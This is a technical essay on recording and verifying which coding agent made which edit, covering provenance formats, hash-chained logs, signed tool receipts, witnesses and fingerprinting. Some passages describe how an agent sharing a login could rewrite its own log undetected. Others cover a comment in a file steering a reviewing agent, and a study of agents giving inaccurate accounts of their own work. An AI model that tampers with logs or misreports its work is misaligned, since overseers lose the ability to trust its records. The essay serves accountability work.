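Agents should probably treat a user's edits differently from another agent's. Dana can change the requirements, but agent B had no authority to overrule her request for a longer timeout. An agent that assumes every unexplained edit is the user's gives other agents' mistakes the same authority as Dana's instructions. But undoing every unfamiliar edit would destroy legitimate work by Dana and other agents.

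A would do better to leave the change in place while it finds out who made it. If F recorded sessions and versions, A could see that B had replaced version 1 with a file based on version 0. A could then restore the 60 without touching B's function, and tell Dana what it had done. Without that record, A should ask Dana before changing line 12 again.

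## Provenance records made at the moment of editing

Agent A can safely restore the 60 only if some program recorded B's save when it happened. Git's own record comes too late. A *provenance record* is data about where a piece of code came from and how it was made. Several tools now create one each time an agent edits a file and link it to the commit that follows.

### From edit to commit

These tools rely on a *hook*, a command that the harness runs automatically at a set point, such as just after a tool call. Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, documents the process in some detail:

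1. An agent edits a file or runs a shell command. The harness then runs Git AI's hook, which records the agent, model and prompt.
2. Git AI compares the files with their state at the previous *checkpoint* and credits the changed lines to the agent's session. It credits changes made between agent runs to a human.
3. When someone commits, Git AI combines the checkpoints into a *Git note*, which is text attached to a commit without changing the commit itself.

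The note lists the line ranges that each session wrote in each file. It also gives each session's agent, model, human's name and transcript address. The project is now part of OpenAI. Git AI's *Changelog* describes a later version that links each line to the tool call that produced it. That version also connects a Claude Code subagent's transcript to its parent session.

In the client.py example, the note would link lines 40 to 55 to B's session, provided the hook ran. It may not have, because Git AI's documentation lists edit, write and shell calls, whereas B called `write_file` on a separate server. When Copilot's command-line tool and Codex's desktop app renamed their editing tools, and Cursor added a new one, Git AI silently failed to track the edits until its developers updated it. A missed hook can produce a false record as well as a missing one. If the hook missed B's call to F, Git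 AI might later find the new function and credit it to Dana as human work.

If a commit has no note, Git AI can fall back on the author's email address or GitHub username, since some agents commit under their own name. These identify the product but not the session.

### Agent Trace, field by field

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common format for provenance records so that different products can read each other's records. Cursor, which makes a coding tool of the same name, published it as a draft for comment in January 2026, and it was still at version 0.1.0 in late November. Cognition, the company that makes Devin, names Git AI, Cloudflare and Google's Jules among the format's supporters in a post also titled *Agent Trace* (2026).

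| Field | Required? | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `version` | Yes | The version of the format |
| `id` | Yes | A unique identifier for this record |
| `timestamp` | Yes | When the program made the record |
| `vcs` | No | The version control system and the commit |
| `tool` | No | The name and version of the program that made the record |
| `files` | Yes | Each file's path and the conversations that contributed to it |
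| `metadata` | No | Anything else, such as which formatter ran afterwards |

Within `files`, each conversation has four fields of its own:

| Field | Required? | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `url` | No | An address for looking up the conversation |
| `contributor` | No | "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown", and optionally the model |
| `ranges` | Yes | The first and last line of each block, and optionally a hash of its text |
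| `related` | No | Links to other material, such as a session or prompt |

A range can also name its own contributor, which helps when a session switches models partway through. A record of B's commit might look like this:

```
{
  "version": "0.1",
  "id": "7d0c3c1e-52a4-4b7e-9f0a-3f1f6f2b8c11",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-01T10:05:00Z",
  "vcs": {
    "type": "git",
    "revision": "c0ffee1234567890abcdef1234567890abcdef12"
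  },
  "tool": { "name": "example-harness", "version": "1.0" },
  "files": [{
    "path": "client.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "file:/home/dana/sessions/B.jsonl",
      "contributor": { "type": "ai", "model_id": "provider/model" },
      "ranges": [{ "start_line": 40, "end_line": 55 }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

(The version here is "0.1" because the schema accepts only two numbers. The specification's own examples use "0.1.0", so a strict program would reject them.)

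To find out who wrote line 45, Dana would run `git blame` to get the commit, look up the record for that commit and file, and find the range that contains the line. The record links to B's transcript, which she could not find with Git alone.

### What an Agent Trace record can miss

If A and B run the same model in the same product, only the conversation address and any links in `related` can identify the session behind a record. The schema makes both optional, although Cognition describes the address as the format's "one basic contract". The specification's smallest valid example records only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file.

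An address can also stop working. The one above points to a file on Dana's computer, which a colleague cannot open and the harness may later delete.

F does not appear in the record. The `tool` field names the program that made the record, though it is easy to misread as the tool that wrote the file. A harness could list F under `metadata`, but other products would not check for it there.

The lost update is harder to trace. Dana's search for line 12 starts with `git blame`, which leads to the old commit, so she would not reach B's record this way even if it included line 12. The specification counts a deletion as a kind of contribution, but a range needs line numbers from the recorded version of the file, and deleted text has none.

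A harness could still save a record immediately after A's edit, since `vcs` is optional and the record doesn't need a commit. Cursor's sample code includes a hook that captures traces when files change. If the store kept records of text that no longer exists, Dana could search it for line 12 of `client.py` and find A's session. If the record included a hash, she could also check that the hash matches a line containing 60. The format allows all this, but the lookup procedure would not find the record for her.

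There is no signature field either, so anyone who can write to the store can replace B's address with A's and still have a valid record.

Finally, an agent may run a script that edits files. The specification says implementers should still credit the agent with the resulting code, but lets them choose how. It suggests copying the files before the script runs and comparing the copies with the files afterwards. This works well unless someone else edits a file while the script is running.

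### When a before-and-after comparison credits the wrong agent

Suppose B adds its function with a script instead of sending F the whole file. The script runs for ten seconds and inserts the function without touching line 12. A changes the timeout while the script is running.

| Time | Event | Line 12 | New function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | B's hook copies the file and the script starts | 30 | Absent |
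| 10:00:05 | A changes line 12 | 60 | Absent |
| 10:00:09 | The script inserts the function | 60 | Present |
| 10:00:10 | The script ends and B's hook compares the file with its copy | 60 | Present |

The comparison finds two differences, on line 12 and at lines 40 to 55, and credits both to B. The file correctly contains both agents' work, but the record is wrong because A changed line 12. If A has a hook too, it will credit that line to A, and Dana will have two conflicting records.

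According to its documentation, Git AI compares each checkpoint with the previous one, so attribution depends on when each checkpoint is made. If A's hook runs at 10:00:06, it records the 60 as A's, and B's later checkpoint contains only the function. But if the script has written half the function by then, A's checkpoint may include that half.

A shorter comparison window makes the error less likely, but a script that also runs the test suite could take many minutes. The comparison would credit B with anything Dana typed in that time. Separate worktrees work better because A's edits would not appear in B's copy of the file.

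A recorder can also read the tool calls instead of comparing files. A request to `edit_file` contains the old and new text, so it shows exactly what the agent asked to change. *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) outlines this approach in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. The February version expired in August. The draft combines a full record of the session with a list of changed files and lines, and an optional signature. The list is very close to Agent Trace's format, except that it sensibly renames `tool` to `recording-agent`.

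To derive the list, a program would pick out the session's calls with names such as `Edit`, `apply_patch` and `write_file`, match each call to its result, and keep those that succeeded. The list of tool names would need regular updates, as Git AI's developers found. The method also gives only part of the answer for B's original save, because a request containing a whole file does not show which lines are new. As with automatic merging, the program could detect the change to line 12 only by comparing B's text with version 1, which B's transcript does not contain. Scripts have a similar problem, since a shell command rarely lists the lines it will change.

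Nobody had tested this part of the draft on real data. Its session format has more support, because Birkholz and Heldt based it on 1,452 sessions from five coding products, all aimed at fixing known security flaws. Cursor's logs had no timestamps, model names or session identifiers, so the conversion program had to make up an identifier for each session. These identifiers can be used to distinguish two log files, but not to match a session to a tool server's log.

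### Keeping the link through rebases and squashes

An accurate record can still lose its connection to the code. Git calculates a commit's ID from its contents and its place in the history. A *rebase* recreates a series of commits on a new starting point, and a *squash* combines several commits into one. Both produce new IDs, so a record filed under an old ID no longer matches any commit in the current history.

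| | Storage | Most precise link | After a rebase or squash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Trace | Left to the implementer | A range of lines to a conversation | Left to the implementer |
| Git AI | Git notes or a separate server | A line to a tool call | Moves the notes to the new commits |
| Agent Blame | Its own database | Characters to a tool call | Matches the text of the old and new commits |

Agent Trace's optional hash could help a program find a block of code again under a new commit, but only if the text hasn't changed. If a harness hashed B's function in version 2, the formatter's new line breaks would stop the hash from matching in version 3. Users of Jujutsu, a newer version control system, have less trouble because they can file a record under a change ID that survives rebases.

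Git AI detects each Git operation and rewrites the notes to match, usually within a tenth of a second. After a squash, for instance, it merges the notes from the original commits. Its documentation lists some gaps, including `git mv`, which renames or moves a file.

Git AI's *Improved Attribution and Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that some squashes, rebases and pull requests from forks had dropped notes or credited code to the wrong author. The developers later rewrote this part of the program after teams lost attribution under heavy load, and began testing it with random sequences of Git operations. In repositories with about a thousand commits an hour, some notes never reached the shared copy because too many people were updating them at once. Git AI now offers a separate server for such projects. The changelog does not give error rates, so it is hard to tell how much these problems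 affect an ordinary project.

Agent Blame, which Zed Industries released on 3 December 2026 as part of its Delta product, tracks agent edits without relying on commit IDs. Delta's database stores each edit with the tool call that made it, down to the characters within a line (Dethlefsen, 2026, *Introducing Agent Blame*). If Dana renamed a variable in B's function, Delta could in principle still link the rest of the line to B, which `git blame` cannot do. After a rebase or squash, Delta looks for the same text in the new commit and follows the match back to the conversation. For squashes and rebases made on GitHub, this requires the team to install Delta's GitHub app.

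Matching by text may be unreliable for short, common lines such as `timeout = 30`, which could easily appear in several places. Rahman and colleagues had this problem with short, common lines when they tracked code through Git. Zed has promised technical details but had not published them at release, so it is unclear how Agent Blame handles duplicates or reformatted code. The database might still contain A's 60, since it stores edits instead of commits, but Agent Blame starts from a line in the current code, where the 60 no longer appears.

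### What 45 sessions of logs contained

Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, measured how far ordinary agent logs can support records like these. Their program turns a harness's raw logs into a smaller record of events. They ran it on every transcript from GitHub Copilot's agent mode on Khan's workstation at Intel, which covered 45 sessions of real work from April to October 2026.

The agents requested 3,548 edits, and 40 (1.1%) never received confirmation of success. A hook that recorded edits when they were requested would therefore have credited agents with 40 changes that may never have happened. Recording an edit only after its call succeeds avoids most of these errors. But some of the 40 calls got no reply, and a server can write a file and then fail before it replies. It would be safer to record those calls as "unknown" and check the file.

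Khan and K S also found 24 pairs of sessions in which one session read a file that the other had been the last to edit. They then tested a rule that links two sessions if the second starts within ten minutes of the first one ending. The rule flagged seven pairs, six of which were among the 24, so it found only a quarter of them. The median gap between the edit and the later read was 8.8 days. The rule would also miss A and B, since neither session ended before the other began.

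The figure of 24 is uncertain because Khan and K S matched files by path, not content. Suppose A edits `client.py` on Monday, Dana restores the old version by hand on Tuesday, and B reads it on Wednesday. Matching by path links A to B, although B saw nothing that A wrote. Khan and K S describe a method that compares content hashes, but the prototype does not use it yet. So the result shows that timing and file paths produce very different results, but not that the paths are always right.

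The raw logs also contained secrets. Strings that looked like passwords or access tokens appeared in 1,326 log entries across 16 of the 45 sessions. Most were only possible matches, but 208 entries contained strings in the exact format of a real token, with five different tokens in all. Only 44 of the 1,326 entries were people's prompts. The rest were the agents' messages and the arguments they passed to tools. A team that shares transcripts so that colleagues can follow links from the code may therefore be sharing credentials too.

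The program's own record contained no such strings and was 20% of the size of the raw logs (15.2 MB instead of 76.1 MB), because it leaves out all prompts, commands and file contents, and stores a hash in place of each file's path. This also limits attribution. Dana could learn from the record that B's session edited `client.py` at a certain time, but not that the edit changed line 12.

All the data came from one developer who used one product, mostly to test computer chips and build internal tools. Khan and K S present the work as a pilot study, and another team's rates could be quite different.

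### Hash-chained logs

The Soei program protects its record with a *hash chain*, as does the log that Nguyen and Husain designed. Each entry is stored with a hash that depends on the entry and on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two pieces of data together. For the client.py example, the chain might have three entries:

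1. A saved `client.py` (h₁).
2. B saved `client.py` (h₂).
3. F ran the formatter (h₃).

If someone changes the second entry to "Dana saved `client.py`", the stored h₂ no longer matches the entry. If the forger then replaces h₂ with the correct value for the new text, h₃ stops matching, because it was calculated from the old h₂. Khan and K S tested this by altering one entry in the middle of their log, and the program detected the change.

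But calculating the hashes requires no secret, so whoever holds the only copy can change the second entry, recalculate h₂ and h₃, and end up with a chain that passes every check. This is quick, because rebuilding a chain requires the same hash calculations as checking it, and the Soei prototype checked a chain of 42,398 entries in about a third of a second. If the log is on Dana's computer, any agent that can run shell commands under her login could probably alter it this way.

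The chain becomes useful once somebody else has a copy of the latest hash. If Dana had sent h₃ to a colleague before the forgery, the colleague could see that the rebuilt chain ended in a different value from h₃. The colleague would then know that the log had changed, though not which entry. A single hash is short and reveals almost nothing about the work, so sharing one is much easier than sharing the whole log.

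*AIVS* (Stone, 2026), an Internet-Draft, adds a digital signature over the whole chain, so that a forger also needs the private key. Whoever holds the key can still forge the log. The format conveniently puts the log, the signature and a short checking program into one archive, but a recipient should use a separate copy of the program, because someone who can replace the log can probably replace the bundled copy too.

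The chain protects only the entries that a program added to it, so it cannot prove that every action in a session is accounted for, although Stone presents it as a way to verify this. If the hook missed B's call to F, B's save would be missing from the log, and the log would still pass every check.

### Linking an edit to the request behind it

Even if Dana knows that B wrote line 12, she can't tell whether anyone wanted it changed without seeing the request that B was working on.

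A record can link to a conversation or contain a copy of the request. Cognition argues for links because conversations can be very long and may contain private information. However, some readers may be unable to open the link. On Git AI's platform for teams, only the person who created a session can read its raw transcript, so a colleague could see which session produced a line but not why it was written.

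Dotset Labs has a format that stores the text of each prompt in a Git note, along with the files it affected. The prompt is then still available to explain the change after the transcript is gone. However, any password in the prompt also stays in the note, which other people may download with the repository. The format includes a filter that removes text matching known patterns, such as API keys, but it will miss secrets that do not fit a pattern. Users can also set how long to keep records.

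Xiao (2026), in *Who Asked for This?*, describes a stricter system called Reactant. It is for documents, not code, but much of the design would carry over. An author writes a request inside the document, such as `<@edit: shorten>`, next to the passage it concerns. Reactant then handles each request separately:

1. It saves the exact request and the state of the project's files.
2. The agent makes its changes in a separate copy.
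3. The agent submits a list of the text it added, deleted or reworded.
4. Reactant checks that this list, applied to the old text, produces exactly the new text.
5. It installs the changes, unless someone has edited the project in the meantime.

The separate copy and the last check prevent the snapshot error. If A changed line 12 while B's request was open, Reactant would reject B's changes instead of crediting A's edit to B.

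The check on the agent's list would also help with the lost update. Suppose A finishes first, and B then starts a new request but still sends back the old text with 30 on line 12. The file does not change while B's request is open, so Reactant would not refuse the save on the ground that the file had changed. But B would have to list the change from 60 to 30, because listing only the new function would not produce the text B sent. Dana would then have a record of that change beside the request "add a function that retries failed requests", and could see that nobody had asked for it.

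The check cannot show how the agent arrived at its text, because the result is the same whether the agent corrects a word or deletes it and writes a new one. Xiao says the link between old and new wording remains the agent's claim.

Reactant also labels text edited outside the system as having no recorded request, since the change could be a person's typing, pasted text or another program's work. This is safer than crediting every change between agent runs to a human, as Git AI does, especially when some agents work through tool servers that a hook may miss.

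The evidence that people find these records useful is encouraging but limited. Three of Xiao's colleagues used Reactant for over four months, and each made at least 100 requests. One traced a puzzling passage in a student's draft to an instruction so vague that the agent had also changed another file. Xiao reports these as examples of use and did not compare Reactant with other tools.

Reactant allows only one open request per project, which is its main drawback for a team of coding agents. B would have to wait until A had finished, even if they were working on different files. A version for code could open a separate request for each file or function, but it would then need a way to handle changes that affect several of them.

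## Witnesses: who else saw the change

Most of the evidence described so far, such as transcripts and hook records, comes from the agent's side. If a hook misses a save or someone alters the log, Dana needs evidence from another source.

A *witness* to a change is a party other than the actor that meets three conditions:

- It observed the action, not just the result.
- It is independent of the actor, so the actor could not write or change its record.
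- It can be held to its record. If it later gives a different version, someone else can show that the two do not match.

There are several ways to learn about B's save, and only one counts as observing it.

| How a party learned of B's save | What it could report | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| It received or relayed the request | The exact text B sent, with 30 on line 12 | Why B sent it |
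| It read the file afterwards | Line 12 reads 30 | Who wrote the 30, and that line 12 had ever read 60 |
| It read B's summary | B added a function | The change to line 12, which B did not notice |

Five candidates could supply evidence about an agent's edit. They meet the conditions to different degrees:

| Candidate | Did it observe the action? | Is it independent of the agent? | Can it be held to its record? |
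|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Yes | No | Only to its own account, if it signs one |
| A second agent | Usually not | Often not, because they share an account or a model | Rarely |
| The tool server | Yes, if the edit went through it | If the agent cannot reach its log and keys | If it signs entries and someone else holds a copy |
| A proxy between agent and server | Yes, if the edit went through it | Depends on who runs it | As for the server |
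| The operating system | It sees the write, but not the session behind it | Unless the agent has administrator rights | If someone else holds a copy of the log |

How a witness is set up matters as much as what kind of program it is. F received both requests, but it shares Dana's login with both agents, so either agent could probably change its log. F would be a much better witness if it ran on a separate machine with its own account.

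### An agent's account of its own work

An agent cannot be a witness to its own edits, but its account is often the first thing a developer reads. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) measured how accurate such accounts were on Extractor, a 21,000-line Python program that recovers data formats from Apple's software. Claude models wrote all of the program's code and tests.

Leith had a language model split the agent's responses to 678 instructions into separate statements. Two models from competing companies then checked about 3,900 of the most prominent statements against the code, the project's history and the session transcripts. A person rechecked 400 of the verdicts and agreed with 93% to 98% of them, depending on the type of statement. The examples below are invented for `client.py`.

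| Type of statement | Example | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| A checkable fact | "Line 12 now reads 60" | 94.3% |
| How existing code works | "The client gives up after the time on line 12" | 91.1% |
| The cause of a problem | "Requests fail because B's save undid the new timeout" | 89.3% |
| A proposed fix | "Setting it back to 60 will stop the failures" | 79.4% |

These percentages come from one of the checking models, and the other model's were within two points. The figure for proposed fixes is too low because it counts proposals that the user chose not to adopt. Excluding them raises it to 93.4%.

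A response usually contains several statements, so it is more likely to contain an error than any single statement is. Excluding proposed fixes, between 21.6% and 23.0% of responses contained at least one inaccuracy. That is roughly the rate expected for responses with four statements, each with an independent 94.3% chance of being right.

Some of the errors contradicted the agent's own work. It told the user that four functions were called "millions of times", though the highest count it had found, 33 seconds earlier, was 296,681. In another case, it said a missing file was in its sandbox, then ran the same command there and got the same "file not found" error.

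These rates come from one project with one family of models, so they may not carry over to others. Leith scored only the statements the agent made, which leaves out omissions such as the merges that the subagent at Bashi AI did not report. An accurate statement can also go out of date, as A's report about the 60 did when B saved the file.

Leith tested the agent's claims about its own work, not reports about another agent. If Dana asked A what B had done, the answer could easily be less reliable, because A does not have B's transcript.

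### Can one agent witness another?

An agent can witness what it receives directly, such as a message from another agent. If agent B opens `client.py` after A's edit, it sees the 60 but not who wrote it. An agent that reviews A's transcript gets much more detail, but the transcript comes from A's harness, so the review is not a second observation of the edit.

Agreement between agents is weaker evidence if they run the same model. If two agents each accept a false account of an edit 10% of the time, both accept it 1% of the time when their errors are unrelated, but 10% of the time when they always make the same errors, in which case the second agent's opinion adds nothing. Leith's checking models came from different vendors, which reduces the risk of shared errors, and the human check reduces it further.

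If A and B share an account, A may be able to change the file that contains B's report, even if B reported honestly.

Agents are also *steerable*: text they read can change what they do. A comment in `client.py` telling reviewers to ignore line 12 might influence an agent that was checking the file. Sardianos and colleagues point out that content still measurably influences agents even when it is labelled as untrusted. Their design therefore excludes agents as witnesses and does not count an agent's explanation of its own reasoning as evidence of a cause. A simple program that copies each request into a log cannot be steered this way, because it does not act on the text.

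So another agent's report is best used as a lead. If B told Dana that A had been working on the timeout, she would know to open A's transcript first.

### Computers that audit each other

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, developed a system in which networked computers act as witnesses for one another. It does not need one central computer that everyone trusts. It works roughly like this:

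1. Each computer signs the messages it sends and keeps a log of those it sends and receives, protected by a hash chain.
2. The system assigns other computers to be its witnesses.
3. The witnesses regularly fetch the log and compare it with signed messages that others have received from that computer.
4. They run a reference copy of the software on the inputs in the log. If its outputs differ from the logged ones, the computer has deviated from the rules, and its own signed log is the evidence.

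The system Haeberlen and colleagues designed eventually links a fault to the computer responsible, provided that a correctly working computer observes the fault's effects. It also ensures that a correctly working computer can always defend itself against a false accusation.

According to notes from the conference talk on *PeerReview*, a mathematical rule picks the witnesses, which makes collusion harder. Checking only a random part of the logs keeps the overhead manageable in large networks. The researchers applied *PeerReview* to a network file system, a peer-to-peer system and a system for sending data to many recipients.

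This method would suit a predictable file server like F, but not a coding agent like B. If a second run of B produced different code, a witness could not conclude that the first run had broken any rule.

B also broke no rule in the client.py example, since F accepts whole-file saves and B sent one. An audit of F would find no fault, but the audited log would contain both requests, which Dana needs.

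### When the tool server signs

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service an agent calls should sign a record of the call, known as a *receipt*. The protocol is called Sello. If F used it, B's save would go as follows:

1. B sends its request with an access token. The token contains Dana's public encryption key, and the token issuer's signature prevents B from substituting another key.
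2. F checks the token, then carries out the save or refuses it.
3. F prepares a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the request and the result.
4. F encrypts the receipt so that only Dana can read it, and signs it with its own key.
5. F publishes the receipt in a public log that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones.

The log stores each receipt under a hash of the token. Dana can calculate the same hash, find the receipts, check F's signature and decrypt them. If A and B used the same token, their receipts would be stored under the same hash, with nothing to tell them apart.

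The public log also helps if someone steals F's key. The thief could put an earlier time in a forged receipt, so Sello relies on the time when the log added the receipt. Once F's owner has reported the theft, Dana's software rejects receipts that the log added after the reported time.

The calculations are fast. On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Figuera used a simulated log on the same machine, so these times leave out network delays. Each signed receipt is 467 bytes, however large the edit. Figuera argues for Sello's security informally and does not report any attempts to break it.

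An agent that edits a file with a shell command never calls F, so no receipt exists. A dishonest service could sign a false receipt. The log's operator could also return ten receipts when there are twenty, and all ten would pass every check. Dana could guard against this by downloading the whole log, or by having F publish to several logs that different organisations run.

The biggest obstacle is adoption. Figuera puts it at zero in 2026, because services have little reason to issue receipts. Sello also assumes the agent cannot get the service's signing key. This is reasonable for a service on another company's computers, but doubtful for F, whose key would probably be in a file under the login that B uses.

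### Who signs in the IETF drafts

Two drafts on the IETF's site put the signature elsewhere. Both are individual submissions and neither is an IETF standard.

*Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) describes a receipt that the agent signs. The party that delegated the call can also sign it, but the tool server does not have to. Co-signing would be useful for subagents, because B could sign a receipt for work it had delegated.

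The draft acknowledges limits to what the second signature adds. If the same operator controls both keys, the signatures do not come from two independent observers. A delegating party that signs whatever it receives has not verified anything. The signed part also identifies the tool only by name, so a receipt for `write_file` would look the same for any server with a tool of that name.

In Farley's *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (2026), the program that decides whether to allow a call signs the receipt. That program is typically a proxy between the agent and the tool server. An "allow" receipt shows that the proxy permitted the call, but a separate, later receipt is needed to show that the server carried it out.

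A decision receipt must name the tool and the decision, but it does not have to name the agent. It has an optional field for an MCP session, but the July 2026 version of MCP no longer has sessions. Someone would have to put another identifier in that field before Dana could use these receipts to tell A from B.

Under Farley's draft, a receipt can name an outside organisation as the source of its evidence, but a reader must not count that as independent support unless the organisation has signed the claim with a key that the receipt's issuer does not control. The reader must also get the matching public key from somewhere other than the receipt.

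| Format | Who signs | What the signature supports for B's save |
|---|---|---|
| XAIP | The agent, and optionally whoever delegated the call | B's own account, with or without the delegator's agreement |
| Farley's receipts | Typically a proxy | The proxy allowed a call to `write_file` |
| AgentROA | A gateway that the agent's operator controls | The operator's account of what passed through |
| Signet | The tool server signs its response | F's account |
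| Sello | The tool server | F's account, with a copy in a public log |

The entries for AgentROA (another IETF draft) and Signet (a program for MCP) follow Figuera's descriptions. Figuera scores every rival as lacking a signature from the called service. But in the same paper, Figuera describes Signet's tool server as signing responses with its own key, so the score seems wrong for Signet. Sello may still be the only one of these that combines such a signature with a public log and encryption to the agent's owner.

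### Five places to record

Receipts from F would not explain why B sent an old copy of the file. Sardianos and colleagues propose recording at five points through which an agent's work has to pass:

| Recording point | What it might capture in the client.py example |
|---|---|
| Call to the model | The text given to B's model, including version 0 of the file |
| Tool call | B's request to save the whole file |
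| Message between agents | A telling B that the timeout has changed |
| Write to memory | B saving a note that the timeout is 30 |
| Delegation | B starting a subagent |

The record of the model call is the most useful one here because it would show that B's model received a copy of the file with 30 on line 12, and that nothing later in the conversation corrected it. Operating-system logs can show that B's harness read a file, but not that a sentence in the file changed what B did.

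Each witness numbers its entries separately for each channel. If the tool-call log goes from 41 to 43, an entry is missing. Someone who controlled the log could renumber the remaining entries, so the witnesses also keep publishing hashes of their logs in a place where nobody can rewrite the hashes.

The numbers help only with actions that a witness recorded. If B changes a file by a route that no witness covers, the numbering will have no gap. The design therefore requires whoever deploys the agents to publish beforehand a signed list of the routes the witnesses cover and the known routes they do not. This would let Dana tell whether someone removed a missing record or nobody had arranged to make it.

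Sardianos and colleagues also limit what an investigator may conclude. With one witness and a complete, unaltered record, the investigator may describe what the record contains. To claim a cause, the investigator must also replay the incident. Naming the person or organisation responsible requires all of this plus independent witnesses under separate control. This standard is demanding for a lost timeout, but sensible if someone could lose a job or a lawsuit.

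All of this is still a proposal. Nobody has yet shown that a busy system could afford to record at all five points.

### Watching from the operating system

An operating-system-level monitor can detect changes that bypass F, including those made by shell commands. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) presents one called K-Veritas, built mainly to show that the numbers in a scientific paper came from a real run of the code.

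K-Veritas starts the program, captures its output and hashes the source files before and after the run. It samples processor, memory and disk use every second. At the end, it sends a hash of the whole record to a remote service, which signs it with a key the researcher never holds. The record of one 2-hour, 23-minute training run lists 66 tracked files, 128 files read and 24 subprocesses.

Such a record describes the run as a whole. If A and B both edited files during it, hashes taken before and after would not show which agent made which change. Someone who controls the operating system's core can also feed the monitor false information, as can a virtual machine or firmware that misreports what the hardware is doing. Keita and Homan acknowledge that K-Veritas cannot prevent this. An agent with an ordinary login would find deceiving the monitor much harder than editing a log file.

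Dana could learn more by comparing an operating-system log of individual writes with F's log. If both show F saving `client.py` at 10:00:03, they support each other. If the operating-system log shows another program writing to the file and F's log has no matching request, Dana should look for a shell command or a person with an editor open.

### What a signature proves

A signature on a record has the same limits as one on a commit. It ties the record to a key, but does not show which of several agents sharing that key signed it. It also does not show that the record is true or that no records are missing.

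*Nonrepudiation* means that a party cannot credibly deny having done something. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes proving that a key holder signed, which ordinary cryptography can do, from proving that a person understood and intended the specific result. The second is an open problem because a language model makes choices between the person's request and the action. Dana's signature on B's instruction to add a function would be no evidence that she wanted the timeout back at 30.

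Keita and Homan give a definition for agents. It starts with a choice of which actions to cover, such as every tool call or every file write. A system provides *agent nonrepudiation* for those actions if each one has an entry that fixes:

- which agent performed it
- the inputs and outputs observed at the time
- its place in the order of the session

Afterwards, nobody, including the agent and its operator, may be able to deny or alter any of these without a checking program rejecting the record and locating the altered entry.

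To keep the log complete, the system must also commit each entry before the action can take effect, so that no covered action can happen without one. Telling an agent to keep its own log does not guarantee this, because a fault could make it act without writing the entry.

The definition allows for several agents working at once. Entries need only a partial order, so the record can leave two concurrent actions unordered. Each entry names the acting agent and its top-level agent, and the record also shows which agent started each subagent. If someone later moved a subagent's edit to a different parent, the check would fail.

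K-Veritas has an agent mode that follows this definition. A hook records each covered action before it takes effect. Keita and Homan report no tests of this mode. The record depends heavily on which actions the system covers. A shell command that changes 40 files gets one entry if the system covers tool calls. If the system covers file writes instead, a hook that receives only the command could miss all 40 writes. As with Farley's receipts, the system would also need a second entry to show that a save succeeded.

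Separate keys would at least show which agent signed. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a design for a national system of agent identities in China, gives each agent its own key. Investigators can trace a signed action to the agent, then use a separate procedure to identify the person behind it. This also protects people from false accusations, because nobody can produce an agent's signature on a request that its key never signed. For anything an agent does without signing, investigators would need conventional evidence.

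*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping an agent's keys in a hardware device, as people do with passkeys, with support for MCP and Git. A person could also approve individual actions. In *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a trusted kernel protects the key and signs the agent's log of actions. The paper leaves performance tests and detailed proofs to later publications.

These designs make a key hard to copy, but agents can still misuse it. If A and B can both ask the same device to sign, their signatures will look the same. And if B follows a misleading instruction in a file and makes a harmful edit, the device may sign that edit like any other.

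### F as a witness in the client.py example

Suppose Dana moves F to a separate account that neither agent can use. F now logs every read and save, signs each entry, and sends the latest hash to a colleague's computer. The information in the log depends on how A and B log in.

| Event | Log if A and B share Dana's login | Log if each has its own login |
|---|---|---|
| A reads version 0 | Dana's login reads version 0 | A reads version 0 |
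| B reads version 0 | Dana's login reads version 0 | B reads version 0 |
| A changes line 12 to 60 | Dana's login creates version 1 | A creates version 1 |
| B saves the whole file | Dana's login creates version 2 | B creates version 2 |

With the shared login, F's log would still record both saves, so it would show that line 12 briefly read 60, which Git cannot do. But one agent would appear to have raised the timeout and then restored the old value, so Dana could easily conclude that somebody had rejected the change on purpose.

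With separate logins, the log shows that B had last read version 0 when it replaced version 1, which is direct evidence of a lost update. This evidence depends on B having read the file through F, because F would not log a read made with a shell command.

Dana might still wonder whether F had a bug and wrote the 30 itself. F's signature cannot rule this out, because it shows only that the log came from F. If B had signed its request with a key that F does not hold, Dana could check the signed text, find 30 on line 12 and know that F had not put it there.

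## Identifying the agent from the code itself

If F kept no log and the harness has deleted the transcripts, Dana has only the code, its Git history and the text of commits and pull requests. She can still try to infer who made a change, in one of three ways:

- *Fingerprinting* looks for a product's habits, such as long commit messages. It needs no cooperation from the agent.
- *Watermarking* looks for a hidden pattern that a program put into the text, either while the model was generating it or just afterwards.
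- *Origin tracing* searches archived versions of programs for the place where a piece of code first appeared.

Fingerprinting can suggest which product wrote the code, and a watermark can identify the agent that had a particular key. Origin tracing tries to identify who first wrote the code, who may not be the last to have edited it.

### Recognising a product by its habits

In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) used 33,580 pull requests, again from the AIDev dataset, to train and test a classifier that identifies which of five products made a pull request: Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor or Claude Code. The classifier used 41 features of the commit messages, the pull request's layout, the size and spread of the change, the code and the time of submission. It reached an F1 score of 97.2% on pull requests it had not been trained on.

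F1 combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of the classifier's "Devin" answers that really are Devin's, and *recall* is the share of Devin's pull requests that it finds. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For Claude Code, precision was 82% and recall 57%, for an F1 of 67%. The 97.2% average is weighted by the number of pull requests, and Codex made 65% of them. If each product counts equally, the average is about 89%.

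The most important feature was the share of a pull request's commits with messages longer than one line, which accounted for 44.7% of the classifier's improvement in sorting the products. How evenly the change was spread over files came next, at 10.1%. Features of the code itself ranked lower.

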